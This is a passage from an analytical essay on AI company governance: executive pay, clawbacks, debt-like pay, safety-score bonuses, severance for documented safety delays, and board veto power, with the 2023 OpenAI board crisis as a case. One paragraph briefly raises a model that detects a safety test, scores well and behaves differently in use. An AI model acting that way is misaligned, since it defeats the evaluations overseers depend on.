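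| How the company treats the manager | Expected paid successes with the familiar method | Expected paid successes when trying the new method first |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for every success and never dismisses | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| Pays for every success but dismisses after an early failure | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Pays only for success in the second period and never dismisses | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The new method is slightly better for the company, but the threat of dismissal makes the familiar one better for the manager. Paying the manager only for later success makes the new method clearly more attractive.

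Manso and Florian Ederer tested the idea with people running simulated lemonade stands. InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation* describes three groups. The first received a fixed wage, the second received half the profits from all 20 sales sessions, and the third received half the profits from only the last ten. The third group explored more and was more likely to find a better business strategy. Participants explored less when threatened with an early end to the game, but a payment on termination reduced this effect. The stakes were tiny compared with an executive's career, but *Motivating high‐impact innovation* also found more exploratory projects at companies that promised their chief executives large severance payments.

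A board at an AI company could apply Manso's contract by paying nothing for meeting a launch date and paying more, several years later, for a model that had sold well without causing serious harm. It would tolerate a missed launch or a test that uncovered a flaw as an early failure, but it should not tolerate an accident caused by skipping tests. Because the contract encourages patience and experiment rather than care, a company could use it just as well to encourage researchers to build a more dangerous model.

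### Taking pay back

A *clawback* is a rule that lets a company take back pay an executive has already received. A related rule, often called *malus*, lets the company cancel deferred pay before the executive receives it. Cancelling is easier because the company doesn't have to recover money the executive may have spent.

Most experience of how executive pay affects risk-taking comes from banks. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many bankers collected bonuses for profits that later turned into losses. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated in "The Wages of Failure" (2010) that between 2000 and their banks' failure in 2008, the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. But René Stulz and Rüdiger Fahlenbrach found in "Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis" (2011) that bank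 chief executives also lost heavily on shares they kept, and that banks whose chief executives had more at stake alongside shareholders did no better in the crisis. Holding shares may not stop executives from taking risks they don't recognise.

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators made banks defer at least 40 per cent of senior staff's bonuses, and 60 per cent of the largest, for three years or more. From 2015, banks also had to be able to claw back bonuses for at least seven years. Anya Kleymenova and Irem Tuna reported in "Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk" (2021) that after the pay rules took effect, British banks contributed less to risk in the financial system, but more of their chief executives left voluntarily. Regulators tightened many other banking rules in the same period, so it is hard to say how much the pay rules achieved.

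Laboratory evidence suggests that competition could weaken such rules. In a 2018 experiment for the Bank of England, Qun Harris and colleagues found that people took less risk when they could lose a bonus after a bad result. The effect weakened when participants also had to reach a performance target, whether the target was fixed or depended on how well others did. An AI executive is in much the same position when the board compares each launch with rivals' launches.

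In the worked example, another week of testing costs the executive on the threshold an expected $1.7 million and has a 1 per cent chance of preventing an accident that would come to light while the clawback still applied. Each dollar the company could claw back therefore makes the week worth one cent more to the executive, so the company would have to be able to claw back about $175 million to offset the expected loss. If the clawback lasted long enough to cover every accident, the chance would double to 2 per cent and about $87 million would be enough.

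Real clawbacks are rarely that large. After staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, its board took back or cancelled about $69 million of former chief executive John Stumpf's pay. The bank paid $3 billion in 2020 to settle federal investigations, more than 40 times as much.

A catastrophe would widen the gap. Trout calls companies "judgment-proof" when they could cause more harm than their assets could pay for, because losses beyond that point no longer affect them. Similarly, an executive who can lose at most $175 million has the same financial reason to prevent a $1 billion accident as a $1 trillion one.

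American stock exchanges already require listed companies to claw back executive pay, but only pay based on financial results that the company later has to correct. The requirement doesn't apply when an AI model causes harm, and it doesn't cover shares that vest simply because the executive stays in the job, which is how many technology companies pay. A board that wanted a safety clawback would have to write its own and decide in advance who determines that a safety failure has occurred. If executives decide, the rule will probably never take effect.

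### Pay that behaves like debt

A company's lender gains nothing extra if the company does very well but may lose everything if it collapses. Economists have therefore suggested paying executives partly in something resembling debt, such as a fixed pension that the company might not be able to pay after a disaster.

Suppose an AI company will be worth $100 billion if it finishes testing before launching. If it launches immediately, it has a 90 per cent chance of being worth $120 billion and a 10 per cent chance of an accident that leaves it worthless. The table shows the average value of three kinds of pay to its chief executive.

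| Form of pay | Finish testing | Launch at once |
|---|---|---|
| Shares amounting to 0.01% of the company | $10 million | $10.8 million |
| Options on 0.05% of the company, at a price that values it at $100 billion | Nothing | $9 million |
| A fixed $10 million, payable only if the company survives | $10 million | $9 million |

Only the debt-like pay gives the executive a reason to wait. Shareholders would prefer the launch because it raises the company's average value to $108 billion. Directors who represent them therefore have little reason to offer debt-like pay unless they also care about the public or a regulator requires it.

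"Pay Me Later" (2007), by Rangarajan Sundaram and David Yermack, found that chief executives with large pensions relative to their shares ran their companies more conservatively. Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal later found that banks whose chief executives held more debt-like pay in 2006 had a lower risk of default during the crisis. Neither result proves that the pay made executives cautious, because cautious people may choose companies that offer good pensions.

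An AI accident could do great harm without threatening a company's ability to pay its debts, so paying executives partly in ordinary company debt might not be enough to make them prioritize safety. The Swiss bank UBS has paid part of its senior staff's bonuses as notional bonds that lose all their value if the bank's capital falls below a set level. An AI company could choose another trigger, such as a government order to withdraw a model on safety grounds. In 2014 William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, proposed using senior bankers' deferred pay to cover their bank's fines, no matter who was to blame. He argued that colleagues would then have a reason to report problems early.

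### Bonuses for safety scores

Clawbacks and debt-like pay take effect only when there is an accident, and accidents are rare. A bonus based on a safety score can reward safety work in the year it is done. Boeing has used one since the 737 MAX crashes, and its *2026 Investor Update* (2026) shows how much the safety score counted toward the bonus.

Financial results determined 80 per cent of the company score used to set executives' 2025 bonuses. The other 20 per cent came from a scorecard for "Safety & Execution". The safety measures included indicators developed with the Federal Aviation Administration, progress on a safety plan and the employee injury rate, which was 1.54 against a target of 1.6. Execution covered business milestones such as certifying new aircraft, several of which were late.

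Boeing put safety and delivery milestones in the same scorecard, so good progress on one could make up for poor results on the other. The scorecard earned 15 points out of a target of 20, but the company score came to 131 per cent of target because cash flow and revenue did so well. If the scorecard had earned nothing, the company score would still have been 116 per cent. The board can also reduce an individual's bonus to zero, which is a stronger threat than the formula.

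Microsoft tied executive pay to security after a US government review board criticised it for avoidable errors that had let hackers linked to China read officials' email. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that cybersecurity would determine one-third of the individual performance part of senior executives' bonuses. If that part made up 30 per cent of a bonus, security would determine a tenth of the whole bonus. Satya Nadella also asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for that year, and it fell by about half, to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose to $79.1 million, mostly in shares.

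No published study shows whether Boeing's or Microsoft's bonus scheme made products safer. Boeing reported 30 per cent less rework on two of its aircraft programmes in 2025, but it had changed its training, inspections and leadership as well as its bonuses. Hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software in July 2025, a year after the company's new bonus rule began, but one attack isn't enough to conclude that the rule failed.

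Safety scores can also reward the wrong thing, because a score based on frequent minor incidents is a poor measure of the risk of a rare disaster. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, nine of whom worked for the rig's owner, Transocean. The company still paid its executives safety bonuses for that year because its overall incident rates had been so low, and told shareholders that it had been its best year for safety. After public criticism, the executives gave the bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

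AI companies would find it even harder to choose a safety score for setting bonuses. If executives' bonuses depended on how rarely a model gave dangerous answers in a test, staff could train it to pass that test. A model that detected the test might also score well and then behave differently in use. A bonus for the number of tests completed would reward quick tests, and one for the size of the safety team would encourage the kind of visible spending that Bebchuk and Stole predict.

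Penalising executives for incidents gives them a reason not to find or report those incidents. An executive who stood to lose $1 million for every break-in like those OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in summer 2026 would have had a reason to call it a testing error or to stop looking for more. A board could reduce this problem by penalising concealment much more heavily than incidents, and by getting its information from outside evaluators instead of the executives whose pay depends on what is reported.

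### What AI leaders are paid

No AI company is known from filings or press reports to tie its chief executive's pay to a measure of how safe its models are. Microsoft's bonus comes closest, but it is tied to cybersecurity in general.

Dario Amodei received $18 million in 2025, mostly in shares and options, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*. Anthropic has an unusual policy of paying its seven co-founders equally. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei each now earn a $1.4 million salary. In 2026 each also received options and about 2.9 million restricted stock units, which turn into shares in quarterly instalments over several years, as long as the two stay at the company.

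Because the instalments arrive every quarter, no single launch has much effect on their total value, which is an advantage for safety. But the Amodeis must stay in their jobs to receive them, so if dismissed they would lose whatever had not yet vested, as in Laux's model. Ordinary employees also had a stake in the early share price. Dina (2026), in *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*, reports that staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day.

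OpenAI gave Sam Altman no shares when it reorganised in October 2025, and it had paid him only about $76,000 in 2023. He has invested in other companies that do business with OpenAI, but at that point he had no OpenAI shares to sell after a launch or lose if he was dismissed. Share awards therefore can't have been his personal reason for the one-week schedule for testing GPT-4o, although many of his colleagues did have shares. It is not publicly known whether he would receive a share award if OpenAI listed on the stock market.

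Before SpaceX listed its shares, it awarded Elon Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares in two parts, which Gerut estimates could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion. Both parts depend on the company's market value. One also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other requires data centres in space. This gives Musk a large financial reason to expand computing power, but no reported condition concerns the safety of xAI's models.

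Hired chief executives may have more to lose than their annual pay suggests. Stanciuc puts Sundar Pichai's 2025 pay at $10.9 million, most of it for his personal security. By another official measure, which includes changes in the value of unvested shares, it was $213.9 million. Zuckerberg takes a salary of one dollar and no share awards, so Meta's board has no pay it could make conditional on safety.

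### When the executive is already a billionaire

Courtney Yu of the pay research firm Equilar says founders rarely need large annual pay because "they can just live off the wealth of the equity they already own". Amodei holds about 241 million Anthropic shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*), which were worth about $20 billion at the listing price of $83. The stock units he received in 2026 were worth about $240 million at that price, a little over 1 per cent of his stake. Even if Anthropic made all of those units depend on safety, he might hardly notice losing them.

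His existing shares give him a financial interest in avoiding accidents. Suppose an accident would cut the share price by 10 per cent, which would cost him $2 billion. Another week of testing with a 1 per cent chance of preventing one, as in the worked example, would save him an expected $20 million. But if the delay permanently lowered the share price by 0.1 per cent, he would lose the same amount. The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which would reduce the gain and the loss equally.

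Pay design probably has more influence on executives one level below the chief executive, such as a newly hired head of an AI division, who may have much of their wealth in unvested shares. Outsiders often can't see these executives' terms, because American rules generally require companies to publish the pay of only the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other highest-paid executive officers. For example, Zuckerberg could tie part of Alexandr Wang's pay to an outside evaluator's assessment of Meta's testing, and shareholders might never know.

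## Protecting executives from dismissal

A safety bonus means little to a founder worth billions, and a hired executive may lose more by missing a launch than a bonus could make up. Companies could instead make executives harder to dismiss, or reduce what they lose if they are dismissed. In the opening example, a chief executive who did not fear the directors might give the safety team its four weeks.

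The same protection would cover a chief executive who wanted to give the team no time at all. A board that gives up its power to dismiss someone for delay usually also gives up its power to dismiss them for recklessness. Suppose a careful leader, once protected, adds four weeks of testing. A careless leader, who had tested only for fear of losing the job after an accident, cuts two. If the directors can't tell which kind they have hired, protection increases expected testing only if the chance of a careful leader is above one in three. The chance may need to be higher still for protection to improve safety, because cutting two weeks from a short testing period could do more harm than adding four weeks to a long one would prevent.

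### What each protection blocks

| Protection | What it makes harder or more expensive | What can still end the executive's job |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term contract | Dismissal before the term ends, because the company usually has to pay for the remaining years | Misconduct, a board willing to pay, or a decision not to renew |
| Severance pay | Any dismissal that triggers the payment | A board that thinks a replacement is worth the price |
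| Staggered board | Replacing most of the directors at one annual meeting | The directors already on the board |
| Limits on takeovers | Buying the company against the directors' wishes | The directors, or shareholders who elect new ones |
| Dual-class shares | Outvoting the people who hold the extra votes | The directors, or the holders of those votes if the executive is not one of them |

A challenger has to win at two annual meetings to get a majority on a typical staggered board. The best-known limit on takeovers is the *poison pill*, which lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares cheaply once the bidder's stake passes a set level. This makes the takeover too expensive. Many American states also have laws that stop a bidder from merging with a company for several years unless the company's directors agreed beforehand.

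The chief executive in the opening example is worried about the company's own directors. A staggered board or a poison pill would not stop them from appointing a successor. Either might help indirectly if the directors were impatient only because they feared losing their own seats to an activist investor. Only a contract gives a hired executive direct protection against the board.

### Evidence that protection makes executives more patient

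Juanita Gonzalez-Uribe and Moqi Groen-Xu estimate in *CEO Contract Horizon and Innovation* that an additional year on a chief executive's contract leads to higher-quality innovation. Companies might give longer contracts to more inventive people, so the researchers used regulations limiting contract length, which changed contracts for reasons unrelated to a company's research. Chief executives with more time left on their contracts spent more on exploratory research and gave their heads of research longer-term incentives. The study also links longer contracts to greater risk-taking, which would not necessarily mean more safety testing.

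*How CEO Security Affects Investment Strategies*, a strategy+business article summarising an earlier paper by Moqi Xu, reports that fixed terms encourage spending on research and equipment only up to a point. It warns that in the final years, chief executives who want a new contract might cut long-term spending to improve short-term profits, or start risky projects to make themselves look indispensable. An AI executive could do both by cutting tests and rushing out a major new model shortly before renewal. *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short‐Termism* predicts a similar problem near the end of a chief executive's tenure, even under the best pay contract a company could write. Vladimirov notes in *Contract Length and Severance Pay* that renewable fixed terms are nevertheless widespread.

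Protection against takeovers may also encourage research. Chemmanur and Tian (2018), in *Do Antitakeover Provisions Spur Corporate Innovation?*, studied 3,474 listed American companies between 1990 and 2006. They counted each company's defences, including staggered boards, poison pills and large severance packages. One additional defence was associated with about 9 per cent more patents the following year.

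Better managers might both obtain more takeover defences and produce more patents. To separate the effect of the defences from that of management, Chemmanur and Tian studied close shareholder votes on proposals to remove defences. A company where 51 per cent voted for removal should be much like one where 49 per cent did, so comparing them resembles an experiment. Companies where the proposals narrowly passed produced fewer patents over the next three years than companies where they narrowly failed, and other inventors cited those patents less often.

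The effect was larger at companies that outsiders found hard to assess and in more competitive markets, and both descriptions fit AI developers. But the votes were only recommendations to the board, and losing one might disrupt a company in other ways, because it shows that shareholders are unhappy. Defences raised company value only at highly innovative firms. At the others, which were the great majority, more defences were associated with lower value.

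Researchers have argued for years about staggered boards. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (2017), one side, led by Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen, believes that these boards protect bad managers, while the other believes that they let directors pursue a long-term strategy undisturbed. *Staggered Boards and Firm Value, Revisited* (Cremers, Litov and Sepe, 2014) reported findings that could support either side. Companies with staggered boards were worth less than companies without them, but a company's value tended to rise after it adopted one. Low-value companies were more likely to adopt staggered boards, which makes the boards look harmful in comparisons between companies.

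The published version of *Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited* (Cremers, Litov and Sepe, 2017) found no evidence that staggered boards reduce firm value. It found a positive link at innovative companies and at those that depend heavily on relationships with employees, customers or suppliers. Other researchers then reran the tests used by both sides and found no significant effect, though Cremers and Sepe dispute that result. The average effect on firm value is probably small, and nobody in this debate measured safety.

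Dual-class companies have done well on the stock market, though not necessarily because founders with extra votes can think long term. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes, so these companies might have done well without them.

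### The quiet life

Managers who don't fear dismissal may also make less effort. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested this in "Enjoying the Quiet Life?" (2003), using the anti-takeover laws that American states passed in the 1980s and early 1990s. Companies covered by the laws paid their workers more, especially white-collar staff. They closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profits fell. The managers seemed to be avoiding difficult decisions rather than trying to expand their companies.

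A chief executive's desire for a quiet life could help or hurt a safety team. An executive who disliked confrontation might postpone a controversial launch, but might also avoid telling the engineers that a finished model needed another month of work. Protected managers pay their staff more, which suggests that they try to please the people around them. At an AI company, that would help the safety team only if its views were popular with the rest of the staff.

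Julian Atanassov (2013) found that companies produced fewer patents, and less influential ones, after their states passed anti-takeover laws. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Does Private Firm Innovation Affect Anti-Takeover Provisions in Corporate Charters?* (2018) contrasts his result with Chemmanur and Tian's. Both results were more favorable to protection where competition was strong, which matters for AI. Atanassov found less harm there, and Chemmanur and Tian found more benefit, perhaps because competition keeps protected managers working.

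Sapra, Subramanian and Subramanian (2014), in *Corporate Governance and Innovation*, find that innovation is highest when takeovers are either easy or almost impossible, and lowest in between. This may reconcile the opposing results, because a little more protection could reduce innovation at a company where takeovers are easy and increase it at one where they are already difficult.

The quiet-life and patent studies depend on the state laws having made takeovers harder, which legal scholars doubt. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, approved the poison pill in the mid-1980s. A board that could adopt a pill at any time gained little from a weaker state law. Karpoff and Wittry add in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments* that many companies were no better protected after a new law passed, so comparing the years before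 and after can mislead.

*The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes* (2014) also criticises the data. It finds that some studies recorded the wrong dates for the laws or misjudged which companies the laws covered, and that none of the results it could reproduce survived closer examination. Baker (2025), in *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, applied newer statistical methods and found little evidence that the laws consistently affected companies.

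These criticisms weaken the evidence for the quiet life more than they weaken Chemmanur and Tian's results, which come from companies' own takeover defences. The best-known test of the idea may have compared managers whose protection hardly differed, but that wouldn't mean that protected managers work hard.

### Protection and safety records

Economists have used the same state laws to study workplace safety. Companies that came under the laws committed significantly more safety violations than similar companies elsewhere and paid larger penalties. Accidents and employee complaints tended to fall, but this result was less reliable. Both findings may be right, because inspectors can record violations that never hurt anyone. They don't clearly show whether protecting executives makes work more dangerous, and they have the same weakness as the other research on these laws.

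Accidents might fall partly because protected managers borrow less. According to *Antitakeover Statutes and Internal Corporate Governance*, Gerald Garvey and Gordon Hanka (1999) found that the threat of a hostile takeover leads managers to borrow more. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies had more injuries after their debts rose. Together, these results suggest that protection could improve safety by leaving more cash for it, even if managers cared no more about safety than before.

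Rayfield and Unsal (2019), in *Corporate governance and employee treatment*, found more employee lawsuits at companies with more protection against takeovers. They also found that lawsuits make a company more vulnerable to a takeover, so managers might seek protection because they face many lawsuits. The study covers disputes between companies and their employees, which are a poor guide to whether a product will harm people outside the company.

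No known comparable study links these protections to product recalls or other harm to customers. For AI companies, the closest evidence is the earlier comparison of safety grades, which does not support the idea that job security alone makes leaders careful.

### The protections AI companies already have

Companies usually say dual-class shares let founders think long term, while critics say they make founders less accountable (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, protects its chief executive from dismissal more than most companies do. Only holders of its Class B shares can remove Elon Musk as chief executive or chairman, and he controls most of those shares, according to Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026). The directors therefore lack even the formal power to dismiss him, as heise online's *SpaceX after IPO* points out. Meta's directors do have that formal power.

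In *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO*, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost objected to Musk's control of the company on behalf of large public pension funds in New York and California. They projected that he would have about 79 per cent of the votes with about 42 per cent of the equity, and called him "essentially … unfireable without his own consent". If xAI released a dangerous model against its staff's advice, the directors could object or resign, but they could not replace the person responsible.

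Anthropic's arrangement is more selective, because it protects leaders from investors but not from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its effectiveness depends on the trustees, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together. Employees other than the co-founders will receive a special class of stock that lets them vote on certain matters, and they lose it if they join a rival, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. A founder with staff support may therefore be safer than the trust's majority on the board suggests. This could protect a careful founder from a mistaken trust, or a reckless founder whose employees own a lot of valuable shares.

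Anthropic plans to switch to a staggered board once most of its co-founders have gone. KSL notes that most large American companies have done the opposite this century and now elect all their directors every year.

The planned switch would give little extra protection while the trust still chose most of the directors, because ordinary shareholders could not win a majority anyway. It would matter more if the trust lost its special share or someone with different aims gained control of it. A new owner might then have to wait several elections to replace the board, unless the rules allowed it to remove directors sooner. The delay would help a careful chief executive only if the existing directors were also careful, and it would keep careless directors in place for longer.

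AI division heads who work for a chief executive can rely only on their own contracts for protection, because none of these arrangements covers them. Musk's votes do not protect the people he employs, and Alexandr Wang's job would be no safer if Meta adopted a poison pill.

### The case for severance

Severance is easier to adapt to this problem because a company can choose which dismissals trigger it. Graziano and Luporini describe the usual argument for severance. Some investments take years to pay off, and the board cannot observe them. A manager who expects to be dismissed before the benefits arrive has little reason to make such an investment. Severance makes dismissal more expensive and therefore less likely.

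Almazan and Suarez (2003) show in *Entrenchment and Severance Pay in Optimal Governance Structures* that shareholders can gain from giving a chief executive both a large severance package and some influence over the board's decision to find a replacement. The influence stops directors from replacing the chief executive with someone only slightly better, and the severance makes the chief executive more willing to leave when a much better candidate appears. A company could use the same reasoning to encourage an executive to build a thorough testing programme, whose benefits would otherwise go to a successor.

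Severance can also make it easier for executives to admit bad news. In a model by Inderst and Mueller (2006), a chief executive learns privately that the company's strategy is likely to fail. The executive may hide this to avoid dismissal, unless severance reduces the loss. The company must also pay well for success, or executives with a sound strategy would falsely claim that it was failing and collect the severance. But at an AI company, large rewards for a successful launch give executives another reason to hurry.

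Ordinary severance does not change which choice is better for the executive in the worked example, because it reduces the loss from being dismissed over an accident as much as the loss from being dismissed over a delay. Suppose dismissal would cost the executive $50 million and the company promises $40 million in severance whatever the reason for dismissal. For the executive on the threshold, the expected cost of another week of testing falls from $1.7 million to about $350,000, but releasing the model is still better. For the comfortable executive, the expected benefit of testing falls from $220,000 to about $44,000.

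### Severance for a documented safety delay

A narrower version would pay an executive only if the board dismissed them after they delayed a release for safety reasons. Before the planned launch, the safety team or an outside evaluator would record a specific concern, such as an unfinished test or a result above a danger threshold the company had already set. The executive would then tell the board in writing how long the delay would last. The payment would be due if the board dismissed the executive within the next year, unless the dismissal followed an accident or the executive had hidden or invented evidence. No AI company is known to have such a contract, so the design still needs to be tested.

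A fairly small severance promise could offset the career cost of delaying a release. Another week of testing raises the threshold executive's chance of failing the review from 50 to about 54 per cent, which has an expected career cost of $1.7 million. If a documented delay made severance payable after any failed review, a promise of about $3.2 million would offset that cost. A clawback would have to reach about $175 million to have the same effect, because accidents are much rarer than failed reviews.

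The payment costs little per executive partly because it would usually go to executives whose dismissal was not caused by the delay. Of every 54 executives who collected it, 50 would have failed the review even without the delay. The contract cannot easily identify the other four, because nobody can observe what the board would have done if the model had launched on time.

An executive who is almost certain to fail therefore has the most to gain from inventing a safety concern. To an executive with a 98 per cent chance of dismissal, the promise is worth about $3.1 million, while the week's delay has a career cost of about $260,000. Inventing a concern would be convenient when a product is already late for ordinary engineering reasons.

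A false safety delay might still be better for the public than a reckless launch, which the same failing executive could gamble on instead. That gamble was worth $6.8 million in the earlier calculation, before allowing for an accident, so severance of a little over $7 million would make a documented delay more attractive. Shareholders might reasonably resent paying a failing executive to avoid a dangerous launch.

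Requiring someone else to document the concern would reduce false claims, but not if that person reports to the executive. A safety team whose budget depends on the chief executive may write whatever the chief executive needs. An outside evaluator would be harder to influence, especially if the company had to choose the tests and thresholds before anyone knew the launch was in trouble.

Directors could abuse the arrangement too. They might wait until the year was over, give another reason for the dismissal, or keep the executive in the job but hand the release decision to someone else. They could also discourage staff from putting safety concerns in writing, which would leave the company less informed than before. Directors friendly to the executive might label an ordinary departure as a safety dispute to justify a generous payment. An independent arbitrator could examine these cases, but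 would have to judge the board's motives, which companies seldom reveal.

A right to return to the job would help an executive who mainly fears losing influence over AI more than money would. American law already provides for reinstatement when listed companies retaliate against employees who report certain kinds of fraud. Reinstating a chief executive would be hard, because a chief executive cannot run a company while its directors refuse to cooperate. A division head could return more easily, perhaps reporting to someone else, though the company might have released the model in dispute by then.

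Researchers could first test severance in a laboratory by adding a boss to Fernández Domingos and Han's racing game, which had none. The boss would dismiss players who fell behind. Each player would learn privately whether the next step needed more safety work. Some players would receive no severance, some would receive it after any dismissal, and some only if they were dismissed after a documented delay. The researchers could then count how often players under each contract delayed when more safety work was needed and when it was not.

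An AI company could follow this with a trial in which the heads of its model and product teams move to the new contracts at different times, in random order. Accidents would be too rare to measure, but evaluators could record how often a delay uncovered a serious flaw. If delays became more common under the new contracts and still uncovered flaws about as often, fear of dismissal had probably been discouraging useful tests. If the additional delays uncovered almost nothing, the contracts had probably made it easier for executives to excuse needless delays.

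## Boards and safety officers with power to delay a release

A company can let someone else order a delay instead of paying an executive to risk one. In the opening example, a committee of directors or a senior safety officer would decide whether the safety team gets its four weeks. The chief executive could then truthfully tell the rest of the board that someone else made the decision.

In the worked example, the executive on the threshold loses eight times as much as they gain from another week of testing. A committee member with a fixed fee, no shares and no responsibility for the launch date loses nothing by waiting, so even a small reduction in the risk of an accident is reason enough to delay. For the same reason, that member might also order a week of tests that were almost certain to find nothing. A company that creates a veto therefore has to agree in advance on what would justify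 using it.

A veto also gives the executive a reason to hide bad news. An executive who decides alone can read a worrying test result and launch anyway, but one who needs a committee's approval may gain by hiding the result from it. Suppose disclosing the result would lead to four more weeks of testing, and the other directors would still blame the executive for the delay. For an executive on the threshold, the chance of keeping the job would fall from 50 to about 34 per cent, an expected loss of $7.8 million if dismissal costs $50 million. Even if the board dismissed anyone it caught hiding a result, the executive would still gain by hiding it as long as the chance of being caught was below about 31 per cent.

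### Formal and real authority

In "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish the right to make a decision, which they call formal authority, from actual control over it, which they call real authority. In their model, a boss tries to find out which option is best. A boss who fails will accept the recommendation of a better-informed subordinate, as long as their interests are similar enough. If *E* is the probability that the boss finds out and *e* is the probability that the subordinate does, the subordinate has real authority with probability

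(1 − *E*) × *e*

Suppose a safety committee learns enough to judge 30 per cent of releases for itself, while managers are well informed about 90 per cent. The committee can veto any release, but managers in effect decide 63 per cent of them (90 per cent of the remaining 70 per cent). The committee could investigate more, but Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates make less effort to learn about their options when they expect the boss to overrule them. At an AI company, managers might commission fewer tests of their own.

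Before they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened, according to the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Altman had told the board a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one.

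### Five days in November 2023

On paper, few boards have had more power over a chief executive than OpenAI's. A nonprofit controlled the company that built OpenAI's models, and the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors without a vote by investors. OpenAI had warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

The board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman in a video call. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Brockman, whom they had not invited to the call, resigned in protest.

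Microsoft owned 49 per cent of the for-profit company but heard about Altman's removal only minutes before the public. Fried and Reiter recount that Microsoft publicly supported the new leadership while privately pressing for Altman's return. Other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, did the same. When OpenAI's chief strategy officer argued that the directors could not have a duty to let the company die, one director replied that destroying it could be consistent with the board's mission.

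Employees had a lot of money at stake. Thrive had been about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. On 19 November, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team. The next day, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless Altman returned and the board resigned. The signatories included Mira Murati, the board's first choice as interim chief executive, and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

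The directors gave in and reinstated Altman on 22 November. D'Angelo stayed on the board with two new members, and the other directors left. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. It is unclear from the letter how many employees signed because they trusted Altman and how many because they wanted the share sale to go ahead. Signing was also less risky than it looked, because they expected Microsoft to hire them.

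### Why the directors dismissed him

Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly because they feared that Altman was releasing products too quickly and too secretively. They accept that the directors may have had other motives, including personal dislike.

The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to investigate, reached a different conclusion in March 2024. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes its finding as a breakdown in trust rather than a concern about AI safety. The lawyers concluded that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They criticised the board for moving quickly without hearing his side. Two directors who had joined after Altman's return supervised the investigation. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the evidence.

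In May 2024, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had several times described the company's safety processes inaccurately. If she is right, the "trust" and "safety" explanations overlap, because directors who can't believe what the chief executive tells them about safety can't oversee it, even if they don't object to any particular product.

In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of the evidence came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked it with the others involved. The directors had therefore stopped depending on Altman by relying on two of his senior colleagues, both of whom signed the letter demanding his return.

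Musk sued over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. Former directors testified in the case about being misled by Altman, according to Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026, but his suit was not about Altman's dismissal, so the verdict did not settle whether the board had good reason for it.

### What the crisis taught boards and executives

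The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court reversed their decision. They had to reinstate him because they couldn't run the company without its staff or Microsoft's money and computing power. They also gave employees no evidence against him, which left his supporters free to explain the dismissal in their own way.

A board that learned from this would check its evidence, find a successor the staff would accept and prepare a public explanation before it acted. But each person it consulted could warn the chief executive. Toner said the directors kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them.

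Loyal employees can protect a chief executive better than a contract can. If half of a board's attempts to dismiss a chief executive would fail, the threat of dismissal is half as strong. But employees may not protect every executive equally, because those with valuable shares have more reason to defend someone who launches too fast than someone whose caution has just delayed a share sale. This is an inference from one unusual case, in which a rich partner was ready to hire almost the whole company.

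### Mission guardians and investors

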